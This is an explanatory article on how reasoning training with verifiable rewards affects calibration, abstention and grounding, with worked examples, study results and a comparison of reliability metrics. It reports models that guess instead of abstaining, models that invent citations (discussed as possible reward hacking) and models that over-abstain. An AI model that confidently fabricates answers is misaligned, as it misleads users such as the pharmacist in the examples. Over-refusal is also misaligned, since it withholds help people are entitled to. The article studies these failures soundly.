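# Capability and reliability in reasoning-tuned language models: calibration, abstention and grounding as training objectives

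## What do calibration, abstention and grounding mean for a reasoning model?

A reasoning-tuned language model is one that its developers have trained further to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first prominent examples, and the rest of the industry soon followed. The extra training has made models much better at mathematics, programming and other work where a program can check the answer.

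Users need calibration, abstention and grounding from a model as well as accuracy. Calibration helps a user judge how far to trust a particular answer. Abstention means declining to answer when the model has no good answer, and grounding means keeping to the source documents when it works from them. A model can have one of these qualities without the others. Whether reasoning training damages them depends on how the training works and how each term is defined.

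### How developers train a reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. At this stage, the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model given "What is the capital of France?" might add more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model to reproduce good responses to sample prompts. In preference training, people or other models then compare pairs of responses, and developers tune the model towards the preferred kind. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style.

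The next stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the judges with a checking program. If the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, it writes its reasoning and an answer, and the program extracts the final number, compares it with 77 and returns 1 or 0. For code, the program runs a set of tests. This binary reward depends only on the final answer, so RLVR reinforces any reasoning that ends in a correct answer, as *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. RLVR also works only where a reliable checker exists.

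*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) gives the typical order as SFT, optional preference tuning and then RLVR. Recipes are less tidy in practice. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and only about ten thousand RLVR prompts. DeepSeek R1's training began with SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, followed by large-scale RLVR, a second round of SFT on about 800,000 samples and a final mixed round of reinforcement learning.

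Many models also go through distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs or token probabilities. A small model can learn to reason this way without any RLVR of its own, and it may also pick up the teacher's patterns of confidence. By 2026 several laboratories were training specialist models separately and distilling them into one. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4. A finished reasoning model therefore differs in several ways from the pretrained model it started from, so comparing the two cannot by itself show that RLVR caused a change in reliability.

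### How GRPO turns answers into an update

The checking program returns only a number, and an algorithm has to turn that number into a change in the model. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same question many times (64 times in the original experiments), and each answer receives a reward r. GRPO then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

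advantage = (r − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer, including the reasoning, gets that answer's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the model from changing too abruptly.

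With one correct answer in eight instead of two, that answer's advantage rises to about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly, whether the reasoning behind it was sound or lucky. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. Under a binary reward, "I don't know" receives 0, the same as a wrong answer, so its advantage in the first example is also −0.58.

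*DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model to score answers, and its training method raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. RLVR replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks answers.

### The terms in one example

Suppose a pharmacist gives a model a dosing guide and a six-year-old's record, and asks what dose of a drug the child should receive. The guide sets the dose at 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, but the record gives only the child's age, not their weight. The model should point out that the weight is missing and ask for it, rather than assume the child weighs 20 kg and answer "200 mg".

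Now suppose the pharmacist asks 100 such questions, 50 with the weight on record and 50 without. The model correctly answers all 50 with a recorded weight. For the other 50, it guesses a typical weight and gets the dose right 15 times, so its overall accuracy is 65%.

**Calibration** is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being correct, so answers given at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. If the model gets 65 of its hundred answers right and assigns 65% confidence to each, it is perfectly calibrated over the set, but its confidence is useless for deciding which doses to check. It lacks **discrimination**, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A second model might assign 99% confidence when the weight is on record and 90% when it is not. It discriminates far better because its confidence separates the safe questions from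 the risky ones, but it is badly calibrated, since only 30% of its "90%" answers are right.

**Abstention** is declining to give a definite answer because knowledge or information is missing, as distinct from refusing on safety grounds. It is a decision, where confidence is only an estimate. A model that prints "200 mg, 30% confident" for each child with no recorded weight has a calibrated number and has still put a dose in front of a pharmacist that it should have held back. Declining all hundred questions, on the other hand, would produce no wrong doses and no help. That is over-abstention: declining questions that the model would have answered correctly. Coverage, the share of questions the model answers, would fall to zero. (Taken strictly, the definition also counts the 15 lucky guesses as correct answers lost, though no pharmacist would miss them.)

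**Grounding** means keeping claims to what the supplied documents, search results or tool outputs support. Neither document gives a weight of 20 kg, so "200 mg" is ungrounded even if the child does weigh 20 kg. It is also a hallucination, which here means a plausible but false or unsupported statement presented as fact. A grounded answer can still be wrong. If the guide misprints the dose as 100 mg per kilogram, a model that follows it gives a grounded answer that is ten times too high. Abstaining does not guarantee grounding either, because a model can decline to name a dose and still add a warning about kidney disease that the guide does not contain.

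### Missing information and missing knowledge

Nobody could work out the child's dose from those two documents, because they don't give the child's weight. A larger model or a longer chain of reasoning would not help, so the model needs to ask for the weight. The pharmacist might instead ask for the maximum daily dose of a rarely used drug, without providing any documents. That answer is in a reference book, but only some models may have learned it. In this case, a more capable model or a search tool would reduce the need to abstain.

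*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied only missing knowledge, using questions that all had verifiable answers. The researchers let a model answer or abstain and, after each abstention, made it give its best guess. The guess shows whether abstaining avoided an error or withheld a correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, given permission to say "I don't know" when uncertain, answered only 29% of questions about little-known facts. It withheld 88% of the answers that would have been wrong, but also 53% of those that would have been right. Meta's small Llama 3 model, given the same permission, declined nearly every question.

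Such a check does not work on the pharmacist's question, because a model forced to guess the missing weight can be right only by luck. A test that mixes the two kinds of question can therefore reward a model for the wrong skill.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

"Confidence" can refer to several quantities, one of which is token probability. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and averaging these over the answer gives a score. This takes almost no extra compute, but many commercial models do not expose the probabilities; Zong and colleagues could use the score on only one of their three models. The score also depends on wording, since "200 mg" and "0.2 g" split the probability of the same answer. In a reasoning model, the text before the final answer has usually already reached 200 mg, so the answer's tokens get probabilities near 1 however weak the reasoning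 was.

Measuring confidence by agreement among samples avoids the problem of wording. If eight out of ten samples give the answer 200 mg, the confidence in that answer is taken to be 80%. But repeatedly reinforcing the most common correct answer during RLVR can make a model repeat itself whether or not it is right, so agreement may then reflect the training more than the question. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a binary reward on questions from which they had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs. Three samples per question gave fewer than two distinct answers on average, although a single answer was right only 19% of the time.

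The last possibility is to have the model state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, and a user can read it. But the number is itself generated text, and Zong and colleagues caution that it may not faithfully reflect any uncertainty inside the model. Their results also include a case where better calibration came with worse discrimination. They compared two ways of getting GPT-5 mini to withhold doubtful answers, matched so that each answered 56.4% of the questions. Ranking the answers by stated confidence gave an error rate of 32.3%, while a prompt that added payoffs and principles of honest assertion gave 35.5%. Yet the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was smaller under that prompt, at 0.147 against 0.202.

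### When answering pays

Whether 70% confidence is enough to answer depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points, the error penalty. As a training signal this is a ternary reward. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

and abstaining earns nothing. Answering is better when p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p(1 + λ) > λ, or

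p > λ/(1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold, t.

| Error penalty λ | Threshold t | Average score for answering at p = 0.6 | Average score for answering at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

At λ = 0 the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived this rule as the optimum for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. In the notation of *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c, and the system should answer when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. Setting c = 1/(1 + λ) gives the threshold above. The rule also extends to errors of unequal size. For example, if the correct dose is 200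 mg, answering 2,000 mg is a much larger error than answering 210 mg. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general form, in which the system chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss and rejects if that loss exceeds the loss from rejecting.

Some schemes also reward abstaining. With a penalty of λ for a wrong answer and a reward of γ for abstaining, the confidence threshold for answering becomes (λ + γ)/(1 + λ). The main prompt in *I-CALM* listed scores of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so a model following this scoring should answer only when its confidence is above 70%. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) kept the reward for abstaining but set λ to zero, which makes the threshold γ. They applied it during reasoning, stopping an attempt once its estimated chance of success fell below the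 threshold.

Chow's rule gives the right decision as long as the estimated probability falls on the correct side of the threshold. If t is 0.8, the model should answer whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But an error that crosses the threshold lowers the score. Under λ = 9, a model that puts its chance of being correct at 95% when it is really 70% will answer, and lose 2 points per question on average. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off. Good abstention therefore depends on calibration, at least near the threshold.

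### Three meanings of "trade-off"

A "trade-off between capability and reliability" may mean a limit that no method can escape, and Chow's work contains one. If a system has fixed knowledge and already abstains as well as possible, it can make fewer errors only by giving fewer answers. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes how the returns diminish. The first abstentions remove the most doubtful answers, and later ones give up more and more correct answers for each error avoided.

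Few real systems are at that limit. Davidov and colleagues had the small model Phi-3 abstain on 90% of a set of olympiad problems. With their estimate of success, 64% of the remaining answers were correct. The baseline methods reached only 34% with the same model and rate of abstention, because they discriminated less well between correct and incorrect answers.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue for another limit: a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Their "calibration" refers to the probabilities a model assigns to text it generates, not the confidence it states about an answer. The result still allows for a system that never errs, such as a program that looks up answers in a verified table and otherwise prints "I don't know", but such a program predicts text very poorly.

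"Trade-off" can also mean a side effect of leaving reliability out of the reward. If accuracy rises during RLVR while calibration gets worse, the cause may be that a binary reward does not depend on calibration. If so, a different reward could restore calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, and experiments can test this.

The trade-off may instead be an artefact of measurement. When Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini the questions without offering the option to abstain, it answered about 45% of them correctly. When they allowed it to say "I don't know", its correct answers fell to about 23% of all questions. On an accuracy leaderboard, the model would appear to have lost half its knowledge, although only the instructions had changed. Counting the guesses it made when forced to answer brings the figure back up to about 48%.

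## Why does rewarding only correct answers teach a model to guess?

Under a binary reward, "I don't know" can never score higher than a guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) used this fact to explain why hallucination persists. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), described language models as always in "test-taking" mode.

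A test-taker chooses from a finite list of responses without knowing which ones the grader will accept. The grader accepts at least one response and never accepts an abstention, so some answer has a nonzero chance of being right, and giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining. This result is Chow's rule with an error penalty of zero. For example, a random date for a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so it scores about 0.003 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

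The proof applies only to questions that have an acceptable answer. If a question has none, guessing and abstaining both score 0, so the reward favours neither.

Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks, most of which, by their count, score answers this way. Developers use benchmark results to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so the scoring can shape a model even if no benchmark question enters its training. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly but only 20.8% wrongly, because it abstained on most questions. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher despite making nearly four times as many errors. If each error lost a point, GPT-5 mini would rank higher, with −4.8 points per hundred questions against −56.2 for o4-mini.

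In RLVR the pressure is more direct, because the score itself updates the model.

### Where the false answers come from

The incentive explains why an unsure model answers, but not why it has false answers to offer. For that, Kalai and colleagues have a separate theory about pretraining. It starts from an easier task than writing: sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can do this sorting, by accepting a statement if the model's probability for it exceeds a cut-off. The first theorem links the two tasks:

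generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid statements / number of erroneous ones) − δ

The middle term is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 false dates and one true one. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the training text and the share of the model's output that lie above the cut-off. It is a weak measure of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to keep it small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. So if a model can't learn to tell true from false from its training data, it will generate falsehoods even when it is well fitted. This is the case for birthdays, which, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn.

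A further theorem covers such arbitrary facts. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others, so that no fact helps to predict another. The singleton rate is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / (fewest wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

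The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated how much a sample had missed from the items that appeared in it only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, about a fifth of the next birthdays will be new to the model, so it can only guess. For 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 18%.

The bound rests on the strong assumptions that the training data contain no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that the training questions come from the same distribution as the later ones. Kalai and colleagues concede that the last assumption is unrealistic, though they expect more errors when it fails. The bound also applies only while δ stays small. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but its output then no longer matches the pretraining text, and the bound no longer guarantees errors.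 The singleton rate also does not account for at least one notorious kind of hallucination, invented references. Real publications usually appear in many places, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link to once-only facts. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films and varied how often the facts repeated. As the share of once-only facts went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate climbed from about 0 to about 50%. That is half as steep as the singleton rate alone would suggest, but miscalibration rose too, and the bound subtracts it. They then fine-tuned language models on biographies and deliberately repeated as little as 5% of the training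 examples. This made the models less calibrated and cut hallucination by up to 40% without loss of accuracy. The results support the theory in miniature. (Kalai and Vempala, who devised it, reviewed the paper for the journal.)

### One update under a binary reward

Suppose a model gives eight responses to one question: two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The mean reward is 0.25. Without GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, which rescales every value alike, the advantages are:

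| Responses | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.5 |
| 4 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −1.0 |
| 2 abstentions | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The update discourages each abstention exactly as strongly as each error, but wrong and correct answers both involve the decision to answer. Together, the six attempts have a total advantage of +0.5 and the two abstentions have −0.5, so the update favours answering even though four of the six attempts were wrong. The same is true of every group with at least one correct answer and one abstention, because the advantages sum to zero and those of the abstentions are negative.

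The model learns nothing from a question when none of its eight responses is correct, because the rewards are all equal, yet these are the questions on which it most needs to learn to abstain. A binary reward can therefore make abstention rarer but not more common. Even very hard questions discourage abstention. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, just over a quarter of groups with six attempts and two abstentions will contain a correct guess, and training on each of those groups makes abstention less likely.

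Penalizing errors reverses the incentive to guess only if the penalty is large enough. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model trained on school mathematics with penalties below its break-even point abstained on only 1–3% of problems.

### What happened to two models

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on factual questions before developing their own reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, sampling eight responses to each. A larger model judged the answers, and the reward was binary. The models answered directly, without written reasoning, which separates the effect of the reward from the effects of long reasoning. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on the reference answers without a reward.

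| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on answers | 40.0% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Llama, binary reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on answers | 30.1% | 0% | 69.9% |
| Qwen, binary reward | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |

In Llama's training run, abstention fell to zero early on, while accuracy kept rising. Llama had rarely abstained before training, and its errors fell. Qwen had abstained on about a third of the questions, and its correct answers rose by 14 percentage points while its wrong ones rose by 18.5. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, Llama's score per hundred questions would rise from −16.6 to +12.6, and Qwen's would fall from −21.5 to −26.0. Losing abstention can therefore be worthwhile if the model learns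 enough during training and did not abstain much before it.

The fine-tuned models stopped abstaining just as completely as the models trained with a binary reward, even though they were never rewarded for guessing over saying "I don't know". They had only imitated examples in which every question received an answer. A binary reward is therefore sufficient to remove abstention in these models, but not necessary. A developer who fixed the reward could still end up with a model that doesn't abstain if the training examples always give an answer.

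The loss was also hard to reverse. Gao and colleagues trained Llama first with a purely binary reward, then with one that rewarded abstention. Llama still never abstained, because by the second stage it no longer produced any abstentions for the new reward to reinforce.

### Does the habit spread to other questions?

Both models also stopped abstaining on tasks outside their training. Qwen had abstained on 17.0% of questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge set, and 21.8% in BioASQ, a biomedical one, but abstained on none after training with the binary reward. These tasks are still mostly factual questions, whereas RLVR typically trains models on mathematics and code.

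In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems using PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. Every prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. They then gave the models mathematics problems that lack an answer and factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. All four models abstained less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. On the factual questions, the four trained models abstained between 1% and 16% of the time.

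The habit of guessing therefore spreads, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters, although training mostly weakened an ability that was already poor. The test also counted an abstention only if the model put "I don't know" in the final answer box, so a model failed if it explained in its reasoning what was missing but then put a number in the box.

Changing the training data showed that caution also spreads. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, while its accuracy on the school mathematics set GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%. Two of the other three models recovered similarly. Because the tests included no answerable factual questions, the 99% could mean that the model learned to recognise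 impossible questions or merely to decline anything that did not look like solvable mathematics.

Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models on GSM8K without tools and found that the models then made up tool calls more often when no suitable tool was available. Ravikumar (2026), who argues in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* for changing how benchmarks score abstention, suggests that the models had learned always to produce an output. That explanation fits the finding, but Yin and colleagues saw the same rise when they only switched on reasoning through the prompt, without further training. Reasoning itself may therefore add to the problem, whatever the reward.

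### Errors with other causes

Models sometimes give wrong answers even when they can state the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) gives the example of asking whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein made major contributions to physics but did not formulate special relativity. A model may still pick Einstein because his name is so strongly associated with relativity. The researchers wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, each with one decisive fact, and tested models from four developers without web search. When the models had only the two names to choose from, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Rewarding "I don't know" would be an odd remedy for such errors, since the model could already supply the facts it needed.

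*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tried to separate two possible causes of invented citations, missing knowledge and training incentives. It used 900 questions on law, science and medicine, some with well-known sources, some with obscure ones and some with none. A model is unlikely to have memorised an obscure source, so if ignorance is the whole explanation, it should invent citations about as often for obscure sources as for non-existent ones. If training had taught it to produce whatever looks well supported, the two rates should differ, because the honest answer to each kind of question is different.

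Across twelve openly available models at different stages of training, fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Yet the rise was not concentrated where the incentive account predicted, either in the original twelve models or after Naboulsi added three more. Training models to follow instructions would also explain the results, because such models supply citations when asked for them. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", since the study compared finished models and never varied the reward. The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues did control the training, so they are better evidence about cause, though they tested simpler behaviour in smaller models.

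### Models with honesty training

Besides using RLVR, developers train commercial models to admit uncertainty, and the SimpleQA comparison suggests that this training can outweigh the incentive to guess. o4-mini abstained on 2.6% of the questions and GPT-5 mini on 63.2%, though both are OpenAI reasoning models. When Kalai and colleagues told the models that only correct answers would count, GPT-5 mini's abstentions fell to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. GPT-5 mini could therefore guess as well as its predecessor, but it did not do so by default. So we can't reliably predict how a particular finished model will behave from what a binary reward favours.

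Honesty training still had not solved the problem. In November 2025, the researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and each model invented a different expansion.

Ravikumar says the strongest objection to new benchmark scoring is that honesty training is already making progress in teaching models to abstain, so the tests may not need to change. Ravikumar's reply is a conjecture that honesty training helps when a model can detect its own uncertainty, but not when it is confident in a wrong answer. The conjecture is inspired by a theorem about computer programs in general, which Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*.

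In one example, a patient receives two chemotherapy treatments, each delivering the drug at its own rate, and the task is to decide how long each should last to deliver the full dose in the least time. The answer is to use only the faster treatment, or any mixture if the rates are equal. The difficulty is that the same rate can be described in many ways, such as by a fraction or by a program that prints its digits forever. For any list with only one description of each problem, there is a program that answers every question on the list correctly. But a program that accepts every description and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has.

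Roughly, two rates whose digits have agreed so far may still differ at the next digit. A program that must always answer has to stop reading digits at some point, and anyone with its code can write a pair of rates that differ only after that point. To avoid this problem, the program can work for a set number of minutes, then return either an answer it can prove or "I don't know". More time lets it settle more cases, but if the rates are equal it will never settle the question.

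The theorem gives good reason to think that no system can always answer, accept every phrasing and never be wrong. It applies less directly to language models. "Infinitely often" does not mean frequently, and the inputs that the proof constructs to make a program fail can be slightly longer than the program's own code, although shorter ones exist. The theorem also does not involve rewards. Bastounis and colleagues hold that it applies to any artificial general intelligence. Ravikumar does not apply it directly to today's models, which do not reason consistently in the sense that the proof requires. He also notes that abstaining below a confidence threshold is not the same as the theorem's "I don't know" function.

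The conjecture therefore has to be judged on evidence. Ravikumar names a result that would count against it: a model that has an error rate below 10% on a test of when to abstain, with no change to how benchmarks are scored. The test would use questions that can't be answered from the information given, because these are the easiest to mark. The conjecture, however, is about facts that a model states confidently but gets wrong. A model could pass the test by abstaining whenever a body weight is missing from the pharmacist's records, and still give the wrong maximum dose of a rare drug with complete confidence.

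## How is reliability measured, and when do the measures mislead?

Suppose we give three models the same 100 questions. Model A answers 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly, and never abstains. Model B answers 50 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on 40. Model C answers 5 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and abstains on 90. Model A has the most correct answers, Model B has the highest share of correct answers among the questions it attempts, and Model C has the fewest wrong answers.

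| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct / all questions | **60%** | 50% | 5% |
| Net score | correct − wrong, per 100 questions | 20 | **40** | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | wrong / (wrong + abstained) | 100% | 20% | **5%** |
| Accuracy when answering | correct / (correct + wrong) | 60% | **83%** | 50% |
| Coverage | answered / all questions | 100% | 60% | 10% |

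**Accuracy** treats errors and abstentions alike, so A comes first. The **net score** subtracts a point for each error, which puts B ahead. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses the net score as the main measure for a test of 6,000 specialist questions. With an error penalty λ below 1/3, A would overtake B, and with λ above 5, all three models would score less than a program that always prints "I don't know". Even at λ = 1, such a program would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. The most cautious of those models still attempted 42% of the questions.

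Jackson and colleagues define the **hallucination rate** as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. It estimates how often a model answers instead of abstaining when it can't answer correctly. C has the lowest rate, yet half of its answers are false. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If B learned the answers to 30 of the questions it now declines, it would have 80 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 20% to 50%, though it made no new errors.

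Other researchers define the hallucination rate differently. *KGHaluBench* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions. By that measure, Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated on 30% of questions and Gemma-2-9B on 59%, although both answered 38.8% correctly. Jackson and colleagues' formula would give 49% and 96%. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses questions about things that do not exist and counts every reply except an abstention as a hallucination. Hallucination rates from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

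**Accuracy when answering** excludes abstentions. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) uses its complement, selective risk, which is the error rate among attempted answers. The paper reports it with coverage, the share of questions attempted, because a model can lower its risk by declining every hard question.

### Abstaining on the right questions

Researchers can check where a model abstains by including test questions that nobody could answer from the information given. **Abstention recall** is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines. **Abstention precision** is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. A common summary, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two.

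Half of the pharmacist's 100 questions omit the child's weight, so they can't be answered. A model that declines 40 of these and 10 of the answerable questions has 80% recall and 80% precision. A model that declines everything is useless, yet it has perfect recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 67%. Precision also depends on the mix of questions. If only 10 of the 100 questions lacked the weight and the first model declined the same proportion of each kind, its precision would fall to 31%.

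These measures do not work when every question has an answer, because every abstention then counts as a mistake. Measuring over-abstention on such a test requires forced guesses, like those Zong and colleagues collected. Suppose B is forced to answer the 40 questions it declined and gets 10 right. It then has 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, the same as A, so the two could be the same model under different instructions.

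The **risk–coverage curve** separates how readily a model answers from how much it knows. To draw it, researchers sort a model's answers from most to least confident, keep a growing share of them (coverage) and plot the error rate among those kept (risk). A has 40% risk at 100% coverage and B has 17% risk at 60% coverage, and both could lie on the same curve. C's point, at 10% coverage and 50% risk, is far above B's even though C answers far less. A single score does not show whether training has moved a model along its curve, by changing how readily it answers, or moved the whole curve, by changing what it knows or how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

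Researchers often summarise the risk-coverage curve, which plots error rate against the share of questions answered, by the area under it, where a smaller area is better. But the area also shrinks when accuracy rises, even if the model's confidence is random, because the curve is then flat at the overall error rate. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists a normalised version, which compares the curve with random rejection and with an ideal system that rejects every wrong answer first. Researchers can also report the coverage a model reaches at a fixed accuracy, which is easier to interpret.

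### Scoring stated confidence

Three further measures need a confidence value for every answer.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** groups answers by confidence, often into ten equal bins. It then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

The **Brier score** is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

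**AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as how often you would win by always betting on the more confident answer. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

These measures can lead to very different conclusions about the two models from the pharmacist example. Both models get 65 of 100 answers right, but one always states 65% confidence, while the other states 99% when the weight is on record and 90% when it is not.

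| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 65% | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 99% or 90% | 0.305 | 0.285 | 0.88 |
| 99% or 90%, corrected to 100% and 30% | 0 | 0.105 | 0.88 |

The first model scores better on ECE and on the Brier score, which mixes calibration with discrimination. The last row shows the effect of recalibration, which replaces each stated confidence with the observed frequency of correct answers at that confidence. This makes the second model far better than the first. No similar correction can help the first model, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

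Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and that a model can push it towards zero by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The Brier score resists this because it is a proper scoring rule, which is also why it can serve as a training reward. They consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it ignores whether the confidence values are meaningful. But for deciding when to abstain, the ranking of answers by confidence matters more, since recalibration can correct the values but not the ranking. In *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025), recalibration reduced ECE from 0.325 to 0.164 but the area under the risk–coverage curve only from 0.079 to 0.076.

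Recalibration also needs graded answers to similar questions. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) recalibrated small open models on TriviaQA and then applied the correction to PopQA, another set of factual questions. At an answering threshold of 75%, the models scored worse than if they had abstained on every question.

Missing values can distort all three measures. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) counts replies without a valid confidence value towards accuracy but excludes them from the calibration results. If a model tends to omit the value on hard questions, its calibration will look better than it is.

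### How accuracy distorts calibration error

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. If half of its answers are right, its ECE is 0.40. If training raises its accuracy to 80%, its ECE drops to 0.10, although it still cannot distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, derive the general case. For a model with accuracy a and constant confidence q,

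ECE = |a − q|

Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

In the example, the Brier score also improves, from 0.41 to 0.17, while AUROC stays at 0.5. This matters because reasoning training usually raises accuracy. In 40 comparisons between pairs of models, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE.

They propose three corrections. The first compares two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, which kept a median of 78% of the questions. The second reweights the more accurate model's answers to match the other's accuracy. Lowering accuracy from 80% to 50% means counting each correct answer 0.625 times and each wrong one 2.5 times, which returns the ECE in the example to 0.40. The third has both models rate the same pool of answers. When Yang and colleagues used stated confidence to compare models with their thinking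 mode on and off, reweighting reversed the calibration ranking in up to 60% of cases.

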